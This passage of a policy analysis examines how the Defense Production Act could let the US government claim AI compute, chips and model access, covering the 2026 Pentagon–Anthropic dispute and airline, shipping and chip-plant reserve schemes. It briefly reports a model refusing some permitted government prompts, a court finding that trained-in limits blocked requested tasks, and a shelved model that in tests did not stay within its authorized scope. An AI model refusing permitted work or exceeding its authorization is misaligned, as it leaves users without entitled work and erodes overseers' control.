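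Even within the United States, ratings do not always reach the suppliers who need to see them. Russell reported that some vendors do not know they must pass the ratings on. During the pandemic, more than ten companies with rated orders were competing for the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators. The same could happen with AI if several agencies placed rated orders with labs that all rent from the same cloud company. The ratings would put the labs ahead of the cloud company's other customers but would not increase the number of chips.

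### When an order runs into trouble

If a lab accepts an order and later finds that it will fill the order late, it must tell the customer immediately, explain why and give a new date. If the lab gives this notice by phone, it must confirm the notice in writing within one working day.

Either side can then ask for special priorities assistance, which is official help with problems on rated orders. Officials can find a supplier, settle a conflict between orders, or let a company use a rating for something it could not normally rate. The applicant must show that the need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. A lab that needs new chips to fill a rated order would use this process to request permission to rate the purchase. Officials may decline to help an applicant who wants a lower price, a competitive advantage, or a way around a supplier's regular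 terms of sale.

A lab that suffers exceptional hardship can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. Commerce has 25 working days to answer, and the lab has to comply in the meantime unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing. An appeal within the department does not suspend the order either. The 30-day order in the worked example would probably end before Commerce answered, so a lab that objects to a short order has to win interim relief or go to court.

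Willful violation is a crime, with a maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. If the government relies on the Selective Service Act instead, the maximum is $50,000 and three years. A lab's executives would take prison more seriously than the fines. The government can also seek an injunction, which is likely to matter more in an emergency because it can compel the lab to fill the order. Suppliers must keep records of rated transactions for three years, in enough detail for an inspector to tell whether each one complied. For a lab, that probably means keeping logs of which jobs ran on which chips.

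### When an allocation order is needed

A rated order gets an agency a specific service from a specific supplier. Commerce can go further and issue an allocation order if priority ratings cannot meet national defense needs, or if relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. There are three kinds, and each has a plausible use for compute:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have yet to arrive. Commerce might tell each lab to hold back 5% of its inference chips during a military crisis.
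- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it. Commerce could order a lab to pause a training run and use the chips to serve hospitals.
- An allotment caps the quantity available for a particular use, such as the number of chips that may generate video.

An agency can use a set-aside to keep chips idle in case of an attack. It cannot use a rated order for this, because the order has to state a date and a need. The reserve contract discussed earlier would also keep the chips available, but by agreement.

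Allocation takes longer to prepare. Commerce must write a plan that describes the problem, lists the suppliers, sets the percentages or quantities for each use and estimates the effect on the civilian market. The order must have start and end dates. Commerce must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any supplier give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. That requirement would be hard to meet if only one lab had a model good enough for the task.

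Commerce may not use allocation to ration services at the retail level. It could probably cap the number of chips a lab devotes to its consumer chatbot, but not the number of questions each subscriber may ask. The practical difference is small, because the lab would have to limit its subscribers' use to meet the cap.

The requirement for presidential findings of scarcity appears in the part of the rules on allocation. The rules on ordinary rated orders contain no such requirement, apart from the separate scarcity test for energy projects. This difference supports the narrower reading of section 101(b).

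Under the pandemic allocation order, the Department of Health and Human Services made two companies sell it their imported face masks. FEMA officials told Russell that this was the first time the government had used allocation for finished products rather than raw materials. Allocating inference would depart further from past practice, because inference is not a physical good that officials can count.

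### How often agencies use ratings

The Defense Department placed about 2.1 million (84%) of the 2.5 million ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. The Energy Department placed 412,204, Homeland Security 1,536, Health and Human Services 82 and Commerce 13. The Defense Department's total is its own estimate and averages 300,000 a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that the department places about 400,000 a year and that suppliers pass on about another 400,000.

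The Energy Department's experience with ratings is mostly in the National Nuclear Security Administration, which placed all but four of the department's ratings over seven years, for missile programs. The officials who would handle the utilities case may never have written a rated order, and they would have only hours to do it.

Agencies can generally track when they place a rating, but FEMA officials say agencies cannot tell whether the supplier had to displace other customers to fill the order. The total of 2.5 million ratings is therefore of very little use for judging how disruptive they are, since most may have displaced nobody. The government's data also gives a lab no useful average for predicting how a claim would affect its customers.

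### Using ratings to buy chips for a public cloud

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's proposal for a public cloud would use priority to claim newly made chips rather than time on chips that a lab is already running. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that the government should buy advanced AI chips under Title III and use Title I to go ahead of the chipmakers' other customers. A public cloud would then offer the chips to government users and perhaps, in time, to researchers and the public.

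This is an easier use of the Act in one respect, because chips are plainly materials and a chipmaker already sells them, so it could not refuse an order on the ground that it does not supply them. Dodge assumes that the President must first find the chips scarce and critical. On the narrower reading, the government might need that finding if the cloud served the public, because it would then be deciding which civilians got the chips, but it would not need it otherwise.

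The purpose is the weaker part of the case. Dodge points to the military uses of AI, security weaknesses in private clouds and the precedent of baby formula in 2022. But much of the paper's argument is about competition, and its conclusion presents the cloud as a way to break the hold of a few dominant firms. A rated order has to support an approved defense program, and Commerce's list of approved programs has no entry for a public cloud. An official could certify a cloud for military or critical infrastructure work more easily than one used mainly by university researchers.

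Money is another limit. Dodge gives a price of up to $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. At that price, the $50 million the Act allows for a Title III action without congressional approval or a presidential waiver would buy fewer than 1,700 chips. The DPA Fund can hold up to $750 million in addition to the current year's appropriations. Spending the full $750 million would buy 25,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, networks or electricity. A rating would not lower the price, since it does not entitle the government to better terms than other buyers. Congress can add money, but other projects compete for it. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* notes that 2025 legislation included $1 billion in DPA funding for energy-related projects.

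Dodge accepts that government purchases could displace important private uses while chips are short. The displaced buyers would probably include the frontier labs and their cloud companies, which are among the largest. Over several years, the plan could give the government its own computing capacity, which would reduce its dependence on any one lab. It would do little for the utilities, because the department would have to wait for the chips, install them and still find a model to run on them.

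## Claiming access to a model

Agencies routinely use the DPA to get ahead of other buyers of products a supplier already sells. A government that needs a frontier model may also want the lab to drop its usage policy, hand over or change the model, or supply one it has decided not to release. For each demand, much depends on whether the government is ordering a product the lab already sells or a new one.

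The table ranks the demands roughly from weakest to strongest. No court appears to have ruled on any of them under the DPA, so the last column is a matter of judgment.

| Demand | Does the lab already sell this? | Would Title I support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster service on existing terms | Yes | Almost certainly |
| The same model without the usage policy | The two sides would disagree | Uncertain |
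| Installation on government networks | Some labs do | Probably, for those labs |
| Transfer of the weights | Rarely, if ever | Doubtful |
| Retraining to remove built-in limits | No | Probably not |
| Release of a withheld model | No | Not without a Commerce directive, and perhaps not with one |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The only well-documented threat to use the DPA this way came in February 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account, most of which neither side disputes.

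Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

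In fall 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to every AI contract, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

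Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners, or he might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Three days is much less than DPAS normally gives a supplier to answer a rated order.

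Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close".

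### Whether the government invoked the DPA

The administration apparently never carried out its threat to use the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare reported that it seemed to have dropped the threat by 27 February. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions the Act, and Anthropic's lawsuits challenge its exclusion from government work, not an order to supply. Trump did use the Act in June 2026, but to increase weapons supplies after the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

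The posts came close to compulsion. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. Neither gave a legal basis, though the DPA would have been the obvious one. Any ordinary DO rating on Anthropic's defense work would have affected only the order in which it served customers.

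The threat later hurt the government in court. A DPA order would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and Judge Rita Lin of the California court cited this as evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Any administration that needs Congress to renew the Act has reason to take that warning seriously.

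### The litigation so far

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for public criticism, and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage national security systems. Her permanent injunction remains in force, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

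The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, regardless of motive. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly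 building safety restrictions into its product.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

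### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected more to a supplier's power to impose the two prohibitions than to the prohibitions. Its spokesman agreed that the disputed uses would be unlawful, according to Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026). On this view, a clause permitting all lawful uses already excludes them, and the remaining issue is who decides unclear cases.

The Pentagon has a good argument that this should be a public official. Military commanders answer to the President, and through him to voters, while a company's executives answer to neither. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter, or attach conditions to critical technology can create an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

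That court's majority thought the risk was real. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the department call them in real time to request exceptions. If that is accurate, the proposal was unworkable for uses such as missile defense, where an officer may have seconds to act.

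The record before Judge Lin is less alarming. Anthropic had confirmed before the designation that it had no objection to the overseas operation, and it could neither see the department's prompts nor shut down a model on the department's systems. However, an assurance after an operation does not help a commander much, because the commander needs to know while planning it what the model will do and what the contract permits.

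The Pentagon's argument is a better reason to choose another supplier than to compel Anthropic. Judge Lin agreed that the department could buy from any supplier it chose. To justify compelling Anthropic, the Pentagon would also have to show that other suppliers could not meet the need, but Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors to choose from.

### Faster service on existing terms

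An agency that only wants its orders filled first can use the ordinary priority power. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power well established and notes that agencies already use it for software and IT services. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis the day after Hegseth's threat and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

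A priority claim does not change which requests a model will refuse. Anthropic protects its commercial model with training that affects how it responds, software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies on a fix.

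The Energy Department could have the same problem, because searching the utilities' software for flaws looks much like preparing to attack it. The department would do better to order a government version, if the lab sells one, and test it before an emergency. Claude Gov, for example, has monitoring software that records risk scores but cannot intervene, so Anthropic already has a product without real-time blocking.

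### The same model without the usage policy

The government would say that the model without the lab's limits is the same product on different terms, since neither the weights nor the capabilities change. The lab would reply that the limits are part of its service, and that it doesn't sell the model without them to anyone. Rozenshtein considers both descriptions plausible.

Under DPAS, a lab may refuse a rated order from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but Rozenshtein points out that Commerce can direct otherwise. Hegseth's department can place rated orders itself, but it would have needed Commerce to remove this ground for refusal.

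A lab's regular terms are also harder to identify than a factory's list prices. Anthropic gave the department a looser policy than it gave commercial customers, which suggests that its terms are negotiable. But the department's policy always included the two disputed prohibitions, so there is a stronger case for treating them as regular terms than there is for most others.

The government could try the allocation power instead. Section 101(a) lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, and Rozenshtein thinks that language arguably favors the government. He quotes Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". A lab could answer that the phrase concerns how scarce goods are divided and does not let the government rewrite contracts. Allocation would also require a written plan and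 probably a finding of scarcity. An administration that wanted only to delete two clauses from its own contract would have difficulty showing that it was allocating anything.

The facts that helped each side in the Anthropic litigation could hurt that side in a DPA case. Judge Lin described the department's usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically. If so, removing the limit would leave the product unchanged, which helps the government. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. If those restrictions block the disputed uses, removing the contractual limit would not give the Pentagon a product that works for them. The Pentagon would have to demand retraining, and its legal position on that is weaker.

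Bullock suggests that a lab that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, because defiance could be a crime. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, but a lab can't count on one during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. A judge might apply the same reasoning to an order to serve the military.

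### Installation and transfer of the weights

An agency may need a model on its own network, particularly for classified work. Anthropic already provides models this way to the Defense Department or a prime contractor, and it cannot access, alter or shut them down once they are running. It would have little ground for refusing a rated order to install Claude Gov on one more network. But a lab that serves customers only from its own or rented data centers could say that it does not perform this service. Anthropic could say the same about a model it has never prepared for government networks.

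A demand for the weights, to keep and use as the government pleases, goes further. It fits the Act's definition of materials poorly and resembles the lapsed requisition power. A lab that installs models on government systems would find it harder to claim that its weights never leave its control, but it could point to the terms that limit the models' use. It could also cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

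Transfer may matter more to the lab than its place in the table suggests. A government with the weights and enough skilled engineers could retrain the model itself, which would avoid the objection that it was forcing the lab to build something against its will. So a lab determined to refuse retraining has reason to resist transfer just as firmly.

### Retraining to remove built-in limits

Retraining is the clearest case of ordering a new product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has to replace a Claude model with a newly trained one rather than update it like ordinary software, and cloud providers and the department then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations.

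It is unclear whether Title I lets the government order a new product at all. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who argues that Congress would need to clearly authorize such orders. The major questions doctrine supports Baker's view, because under it courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

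The government's best reply is that section 101(a) covers any supplier "capable" of performing an order, even one that does not usually sell the item. A lab that can train a model to refuse a task can presumably train one to attempt it. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make. The Act's definition of services also includes the "development" of a critical technology item. Because Congress wrote the DPA specifically to direct private industry, a court might demand less additional clarity than it did for tariffs.

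This reading is most convincing for small changes. If the Energy Department needed the model to read an unusual file format, few judges would care that the adapted version was technically new. The reading is much less convincing for a change that goes against the lab's reason for existing, which is how Anthropic described the removal of its two limits.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, concluding that the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give. The government would start from a stronger position under the DPA, which grants a power to compel. Rozenshtein still thinks courts might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally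 at odds with its own product.

A lab could also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others, contends that the First Amendment protects design choices such as Claude's safeguards. If training decisions resemble an editor's, an order to remove a safeguard makes the lab express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

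The government could answer that the output of a model on a military network is not the lab's speech to the public. That answer is fairly strong if the model guides a drone and weaker if it writes intelligence assessments. The Anthropic rulings do not settle this question, since the company's First Amendment claims were about retaliation.

Even a lawful order might not produce what the government wants. Anthropic objected in part that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and training it to stop refusing would not make it reliable.

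### A model the lab has withheld

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Suppose the Energy Department believed this model was far better than any other at finding flaws in power-grid software and placed a rated order for it.

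OpenAI could probably refuse the order if it had never supplied the model to a customer. If its own staff used the model, a second ground for refusal would apply, which covers items that a supplier makes only for itself. If the order described the work without naming the model, OpenAI could fill it with a model that it already sells.

DPAS does not list danger as a ground for refusing an order. A lab that considers a model unsafe therefore has to argue that it does not supply the model, which is easier if it has never released it. A lab that sells a model for six months and withdraws it after finding a serious flaw would have a weaker case, because it has recently filled orders for the model. Limited release also weakens the argument. Anthropic has shared Mythos with selected organizations, so it could hardly claim that it does not supply the model at all.

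Commerce could direct OpenAI to accept the order, and the two sides would then argue again over new products. The government's position would be somewhat stronger than for retraining, because GPT-6.1 Astra exists and OpenAI can run it. OpenAI could reply that it cannot provide a version that reliably stays within its authorized scope, which any sensible order for work on the power grid would require. The department could waive that requirement, but it would then be giving a model known to exceed its instructions access to software that keeps the power grid running. The Act's liability shield might protect OpenAI from lawsuits if something went wrong.

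An official considering such an order should first ask for the lab's test results. Title VII is better suited to obtaining them than Title I. President Biden's since-revoked reporting rule also covered red-team results, which show what happened when testers tried to make a model misbehave. A similar rule could alert the government to a withheld model without requiring the lab to supply it. Without such a rule, an administration can only ask the lab to share the results voluntarily.

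Rozenshtein notes that the 2023 reporting rule is a somewhat helpful precedent for the government, because it makes it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. But Republicans criticized even that rule as overreach.

### Access by contract

In May 2026 the Pentagon obtained access to AI through agreements with eight companies other than Anthropic, without invoking the DPA. According to Rozenshtein, even before the ultimatum to Anthropic, several leading labs had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

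Such agreements also simplify any later priority claim. Once a lab sells its model for all lawful uses, that version is an existing product, and the Pentagon can place a rated order for more of it. But the agreements make it harder to justify compelling Anthropic, because the Pentagon would have to explain why eight willing suppliers were not enough.

The department could give a good explanation if one lab's model had a vital capability that the others lacked. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos suggests that this can happen. The agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using the model while the department was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products. The government can't simply buy elsewhere in such a case, and excluding the lab would hurt the government too. A reserve contract could settle beforehand whether the usage policy still applies in an emergency.

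## How other industries trade support for priority in an emergency

The US military has had reserve contracts with airlines since the early 1950s through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF). Airlines pledge aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return the Defense Department gives them a share of its everyday flying. Governments have made similar agreements over ships, satellites, chip plants and vaccines, though one vaccine agreement failed badly in 2021.

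### How the air fleet works

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) grew out of the Berlin airlift of 1948–49 and a shortage of transport planes at the start of the Korean War. In 1950 the military could spare only 100 of its 295 transports for Korea and had to charter 66 aircraft from airlines, according to Chenoweth's 1993 RAND study for the Air Force, *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*. Because of delays in arranging those charters, officials decided to agree terms in advance. President Truman issued the order creating CRAF in 1951.

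The program combines compulsion and agreement. The U.S. Code chapter that governs it, *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, defines the fleet as aircraft allocated to the Defense Department under section 101 of the DPA or pledged to it by contract. In practice, the airlines sign contracts. The Transportation Department, which holds the President's DPA power over civil transport, helps assign the aircraft. It can also call on planes outside the fleet to keep vital parts of the economy running, and the two departments coordinate to avoid counting on the same plane. Agencies that wanted the same lab's chips would need to coordinate in a similar way.

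CRAF has an international segment, divided into long-range and short-range sections, and a national segment for domestic flights. It also has three stages. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* describes Stage I as suited to minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II to a major war and Stage III to national mobilization. As of April 2013, airlines had pledged 64 aircraft to Stage I, 308 to Stage II and 554 to Stage III. Each total includes the one before.

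The head of US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM) can activate any stage with the defense secretary's approval. An airline then has 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage, to have aircraft and crews ready. The military plans the missions, while the airline's own staff fly and maintain the planes under civil aviation rules. The airline keeps the right to refuse missions because of operational risk. This right is CRAF's closest equivalent to a lab's usage policy, but it is much narrower because it gives the airline no say in what the troops do after they land.

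To join the reserve fleet, an airline must pledge at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four crews for each plane, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)* (2008). It must also have a year's experience providing comparable commercial service and pass an on-site military inspection. After that, officials review its safety record, contract performance and finances every six months, and military pilots sometimes observe flights from the cockpit.

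### What the airlines get in return

The airlines' main reward is a share of peacetime military flights. The department sets each airline's share by awarding points for the aircraft it pledges, based on factors such as range and payload. Federal law reserves most military airlift contracts for CRAF members. They earned nearly $30 billion from peacetime flights between 2001 and 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Military Airlift* (2013). A more recent charter contract, which ran until September 2026, was worth up to $4 billion and included thirty companies (GovCon Wire's *TRANSCOM Awards $4B in International Charter Airlift Services Contract*).

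The department guarantees only part of this business. In fiscal 2007 it guaranteed $379 million and expected to award another $2.1 billion. The law now lets it promise charter airlines a minimum amount of business for the year. These promises can total up to 80% of the department's average annual spending on charters over the previous five years, and it pays the difference if it buys less than it promised.

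Charter airlines do most of the peacetime flying for the military, although scheduled airlines such as Delta and cargo companies such as FedEx pledge most of the reserve aircraft. The large carriers cannot easily pull planes off regular routes for military flights at odd times. The two groups therefore form teams, in which the large carriers let the small ones use their points in return for a commission. One carrier told GAO that commissions had reached 9% of the revenue from a flight, and TRANSCOM later capped them at 5%.

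How much peacetime work an airline gets also depends on the type of aircraft it owns. GAO found that Boeing 747s flew 94% of the military's commercial missions in the first ten months of fiscal 2002, and that some members could not bid for cargo work because they had no 747s. A similar scheme for AI would do little for a lab if agencies did not want to use its model in peacetime.

More seriously, the reward shrinks when wars end. In 2013 the department expected its peacetime airlift business to fall by 66% within two years, and some airlines said they would reconsider their membership if their revenue dropped too far. The department also competes with the airlines, because military crews often get the flying hours they need for training by carrying passengers or cargo that an airline could have carried.

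### The three activations

The military first activated CRAF in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Airlines had already volunteered at least 18 aircraft, but the military needed many more. Stage I called up 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. Stage II followed in January 1991, minutes after the air war began, and gave the military access to as many as 77 passenger and 39 cargo aircraft. Commercial planes, including volunteers, had flown more than 5,000 missions by May. They carried about 67% of the passengers and 22% of the cargo airlifted to the Gulf, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1992).

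The military paid the airlines about $1.5 billion. Air Force officials estimated that buying planes with similar capacity would have cost $15 billion to $50 billion. On those figures, CRAF was a very good deal for the government, although purchased planes would have remained available for later wars.

The airlines had a harder time, starting with insurance. When the military activated Stage I, some insurers canceled airlines' policies immediately and others gave about a week's notice. The government had two insurance programs to fill the gap, but different departments ran them and neither started automatically with activation. The war-risk program did not cover domestic flights or accidents during refueling. Several airlines told Chenoweth that insurance problems had kept them from volunteering more planes.

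The airlines also feared losing business. In late 1990, when the military asked them about activating Stage II, they wanted a delay to protect their Christmas parcel trade. Some officials believed lobbying had delayed the call-up until January, but Air Mobility Command said it had not needed the extra cargo planes before then.

The stages limited the damage because Stage I took only a handful of planes from each airline, so none had to give up a large part of its market to rivals. Even so, GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992) reported that some carriers might pledge less in future unless the terms changed. The number of pledged aircraft fell modestly, from 506 in July 1990 to 476 three years later. The military's peacetime business was also shrinking, so activation may not have been the main cause.

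The second activation, for the Iraq war, lasted from 8 February to 18 June 2003. It covered only Stage I passenger aircraft, 47 according to the Pentagon's announcement at the time. Cargo airlines avoided a compulsory call-up because the military carried its long-range cargo on its own planes or under voluntary contracts. Demand for air travel had not recovered from the September 2001 attacks, so the activation probably displaced fewer paying passengers than it would have in a good year.

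In August 2021 the Pentagon activated 18 aircraft from six airlines to help with the evacuation of Afghanistan. The planes carried evacuees onward from way stations outside the country, which left the military free to handle the dangerous flights into Kabul. Federal Times reported that commercial aircraft flew more than 420 flights for the operation. No airline supplied more than four of the activated planes, and the Pentagon said it expected no major effect on commercial flights.

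The military has never activated Stage III, and it now tries to avoid activation altogether. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TRANSCOM gave airlines a classified briefing and asked for volunteers, and five companies agreed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024) reports that they typically landed five or six freighters a day in Poland. TRANSCOM did much the same for supplies to Israel. The power to activate presumably helps TRANSCOM get volunteers, since an airline that expects a call-up may prefer to volunteer on terms it can influence.

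The CRAF fleet shrank from 1,262 aircraft in 2008 to 441 in 2024, partly because TRANSCOM began in 2011 to limit how many it accepted. The 2024 fleet was still larger than the military's stated minimum. But CRAF depends on what airlines choose to buy and what manufacturers can build. In late 2026 the Air Force's mobility chief warned that a shortage of new wide-body aircraft could weaken the program, according to Aviation Week's *USAF*.

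### Ships, satellites and chip plants

The Maritime Security Program directly pays shipowners more than $5 million a year for each of up to 60 merchant ships that sail under the US flag with American crews. Operating this way costs far more than using a foreign registry. The ships carry commercial cargo outside emergencies, and an owner loses part of the payment if a ship operates for fewer than 320 days in a year.

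In return, the owner must sign an emergency agreement. For most of the ships this is the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the DPA. Like CRAF, it has three stages, and at the highest stage the owner must make the full capacity of its subsidized ships available. The government pays separately for the voyages. The owner may temporarily use foreign ships to keep serving its regular customers, a term that a lab with overseas data centers would find attractive.

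In the early 2020s, the Space Force began designing the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve, a satellite version of CRAF. In spring 2023 it was considering the reserve for communications, surveillance and tracking objects in orbit, but had not settled the terms. An analyst at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, proposed fixed payments and preference in government contracts. Craig Miller, who ran the government business of the satellite company Viasat, said modern networks could move capacity to the military in real time, so the government could keep some on retainer without taking over the system. He added that a company would need full compensation if the government could make business decisions for it.

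Satellite companies are harder to protect than airlines, whose planes can stop short of the war zone, as CRAF planes did in 2021. David Gauthier, a former official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, warned that a satellite company is under constant threat once it announces that it works for the military. Similarly, a lab that publicly promised to serve the government in wartime would give foreign hackers another reason to attack it. This is an argument for giving the lab security support before the promise takes effect.

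Under the European Union's Chips Act of 2023, a chipmaker can apply for a favored status if it builds a plant of a kind that Europe does not yet have. The status brings faster permits and can help a national government justify a subsidy. In exchange, the plant must accept priority orders during a declared shortage. The European Commission proposes the declaration, and the Council, which represents the member governments, decides.

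The Commission can then require the plant to put an order for a critical sector, such as energy or health, ahead of its other contracts, at a fair price. The Act shields the plant from liability to the customers it displaces. The plant may object that it lacks the capacity or that the order would be an unreasonable burden. If it simply refuses, the Commission can impose penalties of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each day of delay.

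| Program | What the company gets | What it promises | What triggers the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAF | A share of peacetime military flights | Aircraft and crews within 24 to 72 hours | TRANSCOM, with the defense secretary's approval |
| Maritime Security Program | A yearly payment for each ship | The ship's full capacity at the highest stage | Activation of the sealift agreement |
| Satellite reserve, as of 2023 | Undecided; perhaps a retainer or preference in contracts | Extra capacity in a crisis | Undecided |
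| EU Chips Act | Favored status, often alongside a subsidy | Priority for orders the Commission selects | A shortage declared by the Council |

The European Chips Act comes closest to security support with a priority claim attached. A private facility gets public support, its owner continues to run it, and the public gets priority for its orders. The subsidy and the claim can be part of the same deal. In August 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion in German aid for ESMC, a chip plant in Dresden led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and ESMC's commitments included accepting priority orders. The Act's trigger, a general shortage, fits AI less well. In the utilities case, the Energy Department might urgently need one lab's model even without a general shortage of inference.

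The Maritime Security Program is a better guide to continuing costs. An American crew raises a ship's operating costs every year, much as guards and staff vetting raise a lab's, and rivals without these expenses have an advantage. A one-time grant for a secure building would not cover these annual costs.

A less familiar part of the CRAF statute is the most useful precedent for the wording of the contract. The Defense Department may pay to equip a private aircraft with features the military needs. In return, as long as the company owns the aircraft, the company must fly it for the department during any activation, whatever its other contracts require. If the company removes the features, or transfers the aircraft to someone who will not take on this duty, it must repay part of the money. The Air Force paid for such changes to some of Pan Am's Boeing 747s in the 1980s.

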